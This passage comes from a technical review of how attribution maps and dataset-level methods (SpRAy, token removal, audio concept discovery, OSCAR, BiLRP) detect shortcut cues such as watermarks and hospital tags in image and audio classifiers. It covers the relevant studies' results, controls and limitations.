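Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

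| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Without a warning, no explanation led them to reject it conclusively.

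One-point differences in this table are weak evidence. People who were warned but saw only predictions gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one. The warning also lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3 among people with concept scores, so some of their distrust of the spurious model may have been general suspicion. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, but 52 of the 200 were not familiar with the field at all. The study doesn't show how radiologists would do with X-rays.

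### Watermarks that carry no information

A model can see a cue often during training without learning to use it as a shortcut, if the cue is equally common in every class. Clark and colleagues, whose finding about watermarks qualified the horse example, built their experiment around this case. They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a translucent logo with text that covered about 12% of the pixels. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

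- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it predicted the label.
- Balanced: half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label.
- No watermark: the network never saw one in training.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. In the version with randomly placed watermarks, their AUC fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks scored about 0.88 on both.

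The researchers then computed attribution maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark,

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermark's area}}{\text{average absolute attribution per pixel in the whole image}},$$

which is 2 if pixels in that area receive twice the average. If the maps reflected what the network had learned, adding a watermark should have raised this number much more for confounded networks than for balanced ones. The table shows the actual rise for photographs of cats, with the watermark in a fixed position.

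| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| LRP, basic rule with a stabiliser | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| Edge filter, which uses no network | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Across all three versions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. Someone looking at a single map could therefore hardly have told a watermark the network used as a shortcut from a harmless one. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, highlighted the watermark about as strongly as Integrated Gradients did on networks trained on balanced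 data.

Clark and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with the colour encoding reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But when Integrated Gradients was applied to the confounded and balanced networks, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. This is probably because the bright watermark was now close to the baseline of zero, like the black bar over patients' names in the earlier example. The effect also reversed for Gradient SHAP and the basic LRP rule, while deconvolution and the other LRP rule still gave the watermark more importance.

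Another experiment used the lightness of the whole image as the shortcut. The team darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered images only when the network had learned the shortcut, which is what an auditor would want.

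Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how strongly parts of the test image stand out, and only slightly what the network learned. Their evidence is strong for single maps of this kind. However, they tested only one type of small convolutional network and five methods with default settings. All five methods work backwards from the output, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that hide parts of an image and rerun the model.

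The team also took the absolute values of the attributions, which discards their signs. A confounded network may use the watermark as evidence for "dog", while a balanced one may subtract the brightness the watermark adds. Signed maps might have shown this difference.

The high importance given to the watermark in networks trained without watermarks may also be correct. Their AUC dropped from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 when half of each class had a randomly placed watermark, so the watermark did disturb their predictions. This doesn't explain the similarity to the edge filter, or why several methods gave different results when the encoding changed.

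### Features that help without predicting the label

A balanced watermark may still be useful to a network, because recognising it lets the network correct for the brightness it adds to the fur. A feature that carries no information about the label but helps cancel noise in another feature is called a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two features:

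$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Suppose *y* is the density of a lesion that a model has to measure, and *d* is the X-ray's exposure, which is unrelated to it. Then *x*₁ is the brightness at the lesion and *x*₂ the brightness in an empty corner. The ideal model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y.$$

A model that subtracts the corner input from the lesion input is always right, but it gives the corner a weight of −1 even though the corner alone contains no information about the lesion. If *y* = 1 and *d* = 3, the lesion input is 4 and the corner input is 3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero then assigns 4 to the lesion and −3 to the corner. An auditor could easily mistake the large value on the corner for a shortcut, when the model is using the corner to remove the effect of exposure.

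The corner becomes informative once the brightness at the lesion is known. If *x*₁ is 4 and *x*₂ is 3, the lesion must contribute exactly 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common effect is known.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that most of the methods it examines give suppressors some importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations. It warns that a doctor might distrust a sound model after seeing high importance on a feature unrelated to the disease.

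Whether the attribution to *x*₂ is an error depends on what the explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that reflects what the model does. By this standard the attribution to *x*₂ is correct, since setting *x*₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that experts can't straightforwardly use such attributions to judge whether a model is valid, because a suppressor may not match anything they know about the disease.

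The same ambiguity affects the heart model, which is allowed to use scanner type only to judge heart size. High values on a portable scanner's marker could reflect either this use or the forbidden one.

For linear models, there is a way to remove suppressors from an explanation: multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If *y* and *d* both have a variance of 1, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

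so the corner gets zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal, which first approximates the model near one input with a linear one. It produced fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of synthetic images.

For an auditor, the covariance step can create the opposite error. Suppose a model uses only the lesion and ignores a watermark, but the two have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1 each. The same calculation turns the weights (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), which makes the unused watermark look important. The conditional Shapley values in the earlier watermark example had the same fault.

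Auditors also cannot dismiss every feature that is unrelated to the label on its own. *cc-Shapley* points out that combinations of features can contain information that no single feature has. If two switches are on or off at random and the label is 1 when they differ, neither switch predicts the label, but together they determine it. A suppressor can also cause errors later, for example if a new hospital crops its X-rays so that the corner is always black and the model still subtracts the corner.

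### Better results on chest X-rays

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested a wider range of methods and reached a more favourable conclusion. The models had to detect an enlarged heart. The researchers added a shortcut to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom of the image. The test images had the shortcut in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the shortcut became more common and was nearly 1 at 100%.

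Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the map's top 10%. A random map would score about 0.1, and a map whose top 10% always included the whole cue would score 1. They also compared the maps of each image with and without the cue. If the cue changed the prediction, the map should change too.

Of the five methods that explain an existing network, SHAP did best. It found the tag very well but had difficulty with the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because SHAP scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can easily cover a small tag. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the shortcut, which is consistent with its high false-alarm values on the hand X-rays. Attri-Net, a model that builds a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map, gave the most balanced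 results overall.

These results are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues. The version of SHAP that Sun and colleagues used hides patches of the image and measures how the output changes, so a bright tag that doesn't affect the output should get little credit. Gradient SHAP, which Clark and colleagues tested, uses gradients instead.

The test on chest X-rays was also easier in one respect, because Sun and colleagues used only images whose predicted class changed with the cue, at most 100 for each measurement. The cue therefore had a large effect on every prediction they explained. This selection also makes their 0% condition hard to interpret. They expected a good method not to highlight the cue there, but if adding a tag changed the prediction of a model that had never learned it, a map that highlights the tag may be correct.

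Attri-Net can also show what it has learned about a whole class in one picture. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later experiment in which the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was clearly legible in the picture for an enlarged heart. Faint traces of the text also appeared in the picture for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had planted it only for the heart condition. They suggest this happened because the two conditions tend to occur together. The method needs no list of suspected cues, but it works only for an Attri-Net, so it can't explain a network that a hospital already has.

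Radiologists have also found cues that nobody planted. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a system that generates altered versions of a patient's X-ray to show what it associates with a disease. A radiologist with twelve years of experience looked for confounders in these images, such as a catheter that appeared along with pneumonia. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays and found many of the same confounders. This result is encouraging for expert users, but it mainly shows that the confounders were in the data. The study had no comparison model that ignored the confounders, so it couldn't measure false alarms as a planted-shortcut test does.

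### Differences that people can't see

An explanation might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They used dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and planted one of three cues in the images, which were a small square, a stripe, and noise covering the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not.

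The researchers trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
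|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three kinds of explanation contained information about the shortcut. On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a spurious model from its attribution map, even when the image had no cue and came from a class where the researchers had never planted one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person, but they report no user study to confirm this.

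They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, random heatmaps scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.996 on the other two. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scale evidently depends on how researchers prepare the maps. Unlike these scores, an accuracy of 0.5 means the same thing for every kind of explanation.

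Still, the classifier had a large advantage over an auditor. It learned from many models known to rely on the same cue, while an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such examples. It may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than evidence of the cue itself. High accuracy therefore shows that the two groups' explanations differ, but not that anyone could use them to identify the shortcut.

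### Controls for an audit

The most useful control is a model that saw the cue in training but couldn't use it to predict the label. Clark and colleagues' results show why a model that never saw the cue is a poor substitute. For Integrated Gradients on cat photographs, adding the watermark raised its relative importance by 0.78 in the confounded networks, 0.69 in the balanced ones, and 1.27 in networks that had never seen a watermark. The increase in the confounded networks was 0.09 larger than in the balanced ones, a small difference but in the right direction. It was 0.49 smaller than in the networks that had never seen a watermark, so that comparison would make the confounded networks look less reliant on the watermark than the clean ones.

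Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of ill patients, 800 of them with a tag, and 1,000 of healthy patients, 200 with a tag. Auditors can make a balanced training set of 800 X-rays:

| Training set | Ill, tag | Ill, no tag | Healthy, tag | Healthy, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correlated | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

The correlated set keeps the original proportions and is the same size as the balanced set, so a difference between the resulting models can't come from the amount of data. Auditors should train several models on each set, with the same design as the audited model but different starting weights. They can then explain all the models on the same test X-rays, with and without the tag, and see which group the audited model resembles. If the tag's importance rises by 0.6 to 0.8 in the balanced models, a rise of 0.78 in the audited model is no reason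 for concern.

The auditors also need to confirm that the two groups differ in their dependence on the tag. The spurious score tests this directly, and it can reveal that a supposedly balanced model still uses the tag because, for example, tagged patients also tend to be older. Another simple check is to count how often the tag appears in each class of the original data. If the tag is equally common in both classes, high importance may mean that the model is using it as a suppressor.

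Some controls need no further training. Auditors can run an edge filter on the same X-rays and compare its output with the attribution maps. If both highlight the tag equally, the maps add little evidence that the model uses it. Auditors should also generate explanations for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue accompanies, as Adebayo and colleagues advise.

People who read the maps shouldn't know which model each map came from, and the set should include maps from balanced models. If readers reject 18 of 20 spurious models but also 15 of 20 balanced ones, their high detection rate mostly reflects a general tendency to reject models. The same readers may do much worse with a new cue, such as blur, so a good result with tags doesn't show that they would find other shortcuts.

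All of this requires the auditors to have a particular cue in mind. They can't balance a training set for a cue that nobody has noticed, and ordinary images may give them no reason to look for it.

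## Searching a whole dataset for unknown shortcuts

A hospital could compute an attribution map for each of 50,000 X-rays, but a person who spent ten seconds on each map would need about 139 hours to view them all, and might still miss a small mark that appears in one X-ray out of fifty.

Several methods summarise explanations over a whole dataset, so a person has to examine only a few groups of maps, a ranking of classes or a list of words. Each kind of summary reveals some cues but hides others.

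### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, alongside the horse example. SpRAy groups attribution maps that look alike. If a model recognises most horses by their shape and the rest by a watermark, it should produce two kinds of map, even though its answer is "horse" each time. The team analysed one class at a time:

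1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The team used grids of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Find groups of maps with many links among themselves and few to the rest.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group, and work out what they have in common.

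Step 4 uses the matrix

$$L = D - W$$

where *W* has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 elsewhere, and *D* lists the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose that three maps have high values in the corner and three on the horse, and that each map links only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one corner map also links to one horse map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still points to two groups. The team used a rescaled version of *L* so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

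The eigenvalues were also a guide to which classes to examine first. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, "horse" came first for the Fisher vector classifier but only sixth for the neural network. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse" fell into four groups, which had high values on the horse and rider, hurdles, the watermark in portrait photographs, and the watermark in landscape photographs, respectively. Clustering the photographs themselves sorted them by composition and colour, so it did not reveal these groups.

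The researchers already knew about the watermark, so finding it again was a weak test. They were surprised, however, by a small group of the neural network's aeroplane maps, in which the high values ran along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which turned the sky around an aeroplane into smooth blue bands. They had missed this earlier when checking maps of all 20 classes by hand.

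To check the suspicion, they made the images square in five other ways, including mirroring, cropping and adding random noise. All five lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. Cropping and noise change the picture in other ways too, but all five would be unlikely to lower the score if the padding didn't matter.

A simpler summary, the ratio of relevance outside the object's box to relevance inside it, had not exposed the padding. The network's ratio was low for aeroplanes because most of the relevance was on the aeroplane itself. Comparing accuracy can also point to the wrong cue. Both models recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the network's maps had their high values on the horses and the riders' knees rather than on the hurdles. These photographs often showed the horse from the front, in mid-jump, and the network apparently did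 well on that pose.

A cue that affects nearly every image of a class is harder for SpRAy to detect, because the maps then tend not to split into groups. The Fisher vector classifier relied on plain background in the upper half of aeroplane photographs, but this barely showed in the eigenvalues. The researchers noticed it on a two-dimensional plot of the maps. A tag whose position varies between images is also difficult to detect, since the clustering compares maps cell by cell.

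Maps that share a very rare cue can't form a separate group. With 1,000 maps, *k* is about 7, so each map links to seven others. If only five X-rays have a tag, each of their maps can link to at most four others with the tag, so at least three of its links must go to maps without it.

A group of maps also doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Conspicuous marks often get high attribution even when a model doesn't rely on them, so the maps of images with such marks could form a group anyway. Each group needs a test like the one with the padding.

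### Comparing influence inside and outside the object

If people have already drawn boxes around the objects in a dataset, software can flag suspicious images without clustering. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a method for networks that divide an image into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The networks they tested divide an image into 196 patches. The method removes one token at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

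$$z_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the confidence with all tokens and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the confidence without token *k*. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so a token can be removed without replacing it. Painting the patch grey would also hide it, but the grey itself might affect the network's output.

Two indices then compare tokens outside the box with those inside it. The average index divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside, and the maximum index divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. Suppose the four tokens inside a box have influences of 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. One of the ten tokens outside covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.20, while the other nine have none. The average index is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, which looks harmless. The maximum index is 0.20/0.10 = 2, and Kang and colleagues treat values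 above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

They applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. Three networks with the same design but different training all correctly classified the same 26,317 of the remaining images. On these, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.68 for one trained to reconstruct hidden patches (MAE), and 0.35 for DINO, which learned without labels by matching its output to that of a second network. Because the images and boxes were the same, this difference must come from the networks.

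Comparisons between classes are less reliable, because more tokens lie outside a small box, which raises the index by chance. If influence had nothing to do with location, the most influential token would lie outside the box in 90% of images with a 20-token box, but in only 23% of images with a 150-token box. In all three networks, the classes with the highest maximum index were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", which are all tiny objects. Their high scores may be partly due to box size, though a network may well recognise a puck from the players around it.

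Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring images. They found watermarks and people in sports pictures, but also faulty bounding boxes. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few plants, so the rest of the field counted as background. Because the index picks up annotation errors as well as shortcuts, someone has to separate the two.

The team also tried the method on mammograms and showed examples in which influential tokens lay outside the breast. Neither dataset had known shortcuts to check against, so the method's detection rate is unknown. The method can't flag a cue inside the box, such as a pen mark on a mole. It may also miss a watermark that covers several patches, because removing one patch can leave enough for the network to recognise.

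### Turning explanations into words

Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, gave most of this work to language models. Their pipeline needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Divide each recording into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations of segments, and record how the classifier's output changes.
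2. Train a simple model to predict the output from which segments were silent. This gives each segment an importance.
3. Keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest.
4. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
5. Give a text model the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and ask for five concepts that recur in that class but not in others.
6. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it.

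Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) had already tested the first two steps in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They added a cough to every "happy" recording in a set of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had learned to use the cough. The importance values separated segments with the cough from the others with an AUC of 0.92. In their example, a model trained without the added coughs also gave the cough some importance, but it gave more to the word "great".

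For the full pipeline, the 2026 team used sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. They trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion and another on clips without the companion. The table shows results for the classifiers trained with the companion sound. Recall is the average of the recalls for the target class and for all other clips.

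| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Concepts that the pipeline produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

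Recall fell significantly without the companion in the first four cases, so those classifiers had learned a shortcut. The pipeline correctly identified three of the four shortcuts. It described the other, wind, only as "continuous sound", which might still lead an auditor to listen to the clips.

The pipeline reported none of the companion sounds as concepts for the classifiers trained without them. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because the team had excluded the companion sounds from those classifiers' clips. The dog classifier is a better check, because its training clips contained clocks that it did not depend on, and the pipeline didn't report them. One such case is not enough to estimate how often the pipeline would wrongly report a sound that a classifier doesn't depend on.

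The descriptions can also be wrong. A sound described as "sneezing" was a small dog's high-pitched bark, and the models described some dense applause as an explosion. The vote among six models removes some errors, but it can remove correct answers too. Audio Flamingo Next alone produced all ten concepts the researchers were looking for, including wind, but they could identify it as the best model only because they already knew the answers.

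Silencing segments is also likely to miss a cue that lasts throughout a recording. If all of a patient's recordings contain the same faint hum, silencing a few segments leaves the hum in the others, so no segment is likely to stand out. Room noise of this kind was one suggested reason why the mPower voice model could recognise people.

### Attributes that people can't see

Clusters and captions are of little use if nobody can recognise the cue. Doctors usually can't tell a person's sex from a brain scan, for example, although a network often can. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) studied whether networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease use sex or race as a shortcut, in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*. They saw no clear pattern in individual maps, so they compared how different models ranked brain regions.

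They trained a diagnostic model on data in which the disease was associated with one sex or race, a reference model on more balanced data, and a third model to predict the attribute itself. For each model, they ranked the regions of a brain atlas by average attribution. They then subtracted the reference model's ranks from those of each of the other two models and correlated the two sets of differences. In two experiments on sex, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for one type of network and 0.66 and 0.67 for another. For race, they were 0.32 and 0.08.

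These correlations look stronger than they are, because subtracting the same ranks from both sides creates a correlation. If the three rankings were unrelated and equally variable, the differences would still have a correlation of about 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test that allowed for this, and only three of the six results remained significant. One of the three was the correlation of 0.08, which may have been significant because it was unusually low.

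Their next method, OSCAR, handles the reference model differently. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, again used a task model, an attribute model and a balanced reference model. OSCAR divides each test image into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all the images. It then computes a partial correlation, which measures how far the task and attribute models agree after allowing for what each shares with the reference:

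$$\rho_{TA\cdot R} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TR}\,r_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TR}^2)(1-r_{AR}^2)}}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two models' ranks, and *T*, *A* and *R* stand for task, attribute and reference. Suppose the task and attribute models have a correlation of 0.6. If each also has a correlation of 0.7 with the reference, the partial correlation is 0.22, because most of the agreement involves regions that the reference model uses too. If each has a correlation of 0.2 with the reference, the partial correlation is 0.58.

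The researchers created strong shortcuts on purpose. For the face data, they trained the task model on 4,975 images of blond women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, and only 25 each of blond men and women with other hair colours. The chest X-ray data had the same numbers, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in place of blond hair. The table shows the partial correlations, with ranges for different ways of dividing the image.

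| Data | Task | Attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain MRI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

Hair colour matched gender in 9,950 of the 10,000 face images used for training, so the task model was almost a gender classifier by design. High correlations are expected here, and they don't show that OSCAR can detect a mild shortcut.

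A more informative experiment raised the number of images that broke the pattern from 25 to 2,000 per group. The partial correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays, while accuracy on the worst-performing group rose. A probe would have missed most of this change, because it could predict gender from the ResNet50 face model's features with an AUC of 0.98 under the strongest shortcut and 0.97 after balanced training.

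### Use of the attribute or shared anatomy

Two models can rank the same region highly while using different features, as with the identity and diagnostic maps of walking. The map for predicting sex from MRI included the medial temporal lobe, which a sound model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease would also use because the disease often damages it.

The ordinary correlation between the task and sex models can be misleading. On the chest X-rays, it hardly changed as Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut, so much of the agreement must come from something else, perhaps the layout of the chest. The partial correlation did change, so controlling for the reference model evidently removes some of this shared structure. But the reference model may also use sex to some extent, and a model trained on different images can rely on different regions for other reasons. The researchers therefore call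 their evidence correlational.

Their p-values also need caution, because they tested significance by shuffling the regions, which treats the regions as independent evidence. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM, and ResNet50's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells for images of this size. Stretching those 49 values over a finer grid gives neighbouring regions similar ranks. Shuffling removes that similarity, so the shuffled maps aren't a fair comparison. The pattern was stable when the researchers retrained the models from different random starts, which is better evidence than a very small p-value.

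An intervention gave more direct evidence of a shortcut in the face images. The team reduced the weight of regions that OSCAR associated with gender and raised the weight of those associated with hair. With ResNet50, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. Moving the same weights to other places gave an average of 21%, so their location mattered. On X-rays, the same procedure raised accuracy from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and slightly lowered it with InceptionV3. The correlation on X-rays may still reflect a shortcut. Signs of sex are spread over the chest and overlap with the places where fluid appears, so regional weights can't separate the two.

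Auditors could train several additional balanced models and substitute each for the task model to see how high the partial correlation can be without a strong shortcut. OSCAR also requires auditors to name the attribute and have labels for it. They can use it to search for an unknown visual cue to sex, but it won't reveal that scanner type matters if nobody thought to test for it.

### Shortcuts in pretrained models

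Many developers now start with a large model that someone else trained without task labels, and add a small classifier for their own task. A shortcut in the large model can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) searched for such shortcuts before choosing any task, by explaining why a model represents two images as similar.

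Suppose a model describes an image with two numbers, one for printed text and one for the appearance of the lungs. It gives one X-ray (3, 1) and another (4, 1). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 12 + 1 = 13, with 12 coming from the text. Real models use many more numbers, and each depends on the whole image. The team therefore used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image.

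An explanation method applied to PubMedCLIP, which learned from radiology images and their captions, traced the similarity between two X-rays of patients with COVID-19 mainly to printed annotations. A classifier built on the model's features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on negative X-rays from an old hospital collection, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative X-rays from the newer collection that also supplied all the COVID-19 cases. This is consistent with the classifier depending on text or some other mark of the source, though the 40% is based on only 25 X-rays.

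Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar weakness in the general image model CLIP. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks similarly because of a logo. Adding the logo to every photograph lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on two other pretrained models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, hardly changed. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier's accuracy with the logo was 85.0%.

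In photographs of people holding fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins represented the people and largely ignored the fish. They were trained to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough to do that. CLIP, by contrast, was trained to match pictures with captions, which makes printed words useful. The training method can therefore produce a shortcut even without labels.

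Auditors who find a problem in the pretrained model could warn the developers of many systems built on it. But a similarity explanation covers only two images, so auditors need a way to choose pairs. Also, a feature that is harmless in one task can be a shortcut in another. For example, recognising people helps a model count visitors to an aquarium but can mislead a model that identifies the fish people are holding.

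Kauffmann and colleagues also studied models that detect faulty products by comparing them with pictures of good ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every such model in its study used shortcuts at least some of the time. One model the team examined adds up pixel differences. Its explanation maps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background.

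Part of the explanation was scattered across the picture, but expressing it in terms of coarse and fine patterns instead of pixels showed that this part came mainly from very fine detail. When a better method of shrinking the photographs removed that detail, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### Which cues the methods can reveal

The table compares the methods by four properties of a cue. A cue is visible if people can perceive it once they know where to look, and nameable if it has a word or label.

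| Method | Visible? | Localised? | Frequent? | Nameable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Needed to interpret a group | Yes, in roughly the same place each time | Yes, but not in every image | Not needed |
| Token removal | Needed to interpret the image | Yes, and outside the object's box | Not needed for one image | Not needed |
| Audio concepts | Captioning models must hear it | Yes, in time | Yes, in several of the 30 recordings | Captioning models must have a word for it |
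| OSCAR | Not needed | Works best if it is, in aligned images | Yes, across the dataset | Auditors must have labels for it |
| BiLRP | Needed to interpret the pair | Yes, but the place can differ between images | Not needed for one pair | Not needed |

A hospital tag meets all four conditions, but a person's identity usually fails most of them, even with good images and a large dataset. The features that identify one person differ from those that identify another, so a model can use identity on every record without using any one cue often. The audio pipeline, for example, looks for concepts that recur across a class. Accurate descriptions of each patient's voice would have little in common, and a captioning model would probably label every voice "speech" anyway.

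SpRAy might put one person's maps in a small group. That alone would mean little, because recordings of the same person resemble each other and are likely to have similar maps in any model. Auditors could check how closely the groups match the people recorded, and then cluster the raw recordings in the same way. If the maps separate people no better than the recordings do, the groups give no evidence that the model relies on identity.

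OSCAR has a different problem, because its reference model needs training data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label. Auditors can find such data when the attribute is sex, because there are women with and without pleural effusion. But if each subject is either ill or healthy throughout the study, identity always predicts the label. The label-shuffling test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how much a model can gain from recognising people without identifying the features the model uses.

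## Finding identity in a model's internal representation

The label-shuffling test works by training new models, so it doesn't show whether a model already in use at a hospital recognises people. An attribution map may not show this either, because it scores each part of the input separately, and identity often lies in a combination of parts. Many people have brown eyes or a wide mouth, but the exact arrangement of someone's features may be unique to them. The map for a model that recognises faces could have moderate values all over the face, much like the map for a model that checks faces for signs of illness. In the gait data, the runners' identities were similarly spread over most of the 1,200 variables.

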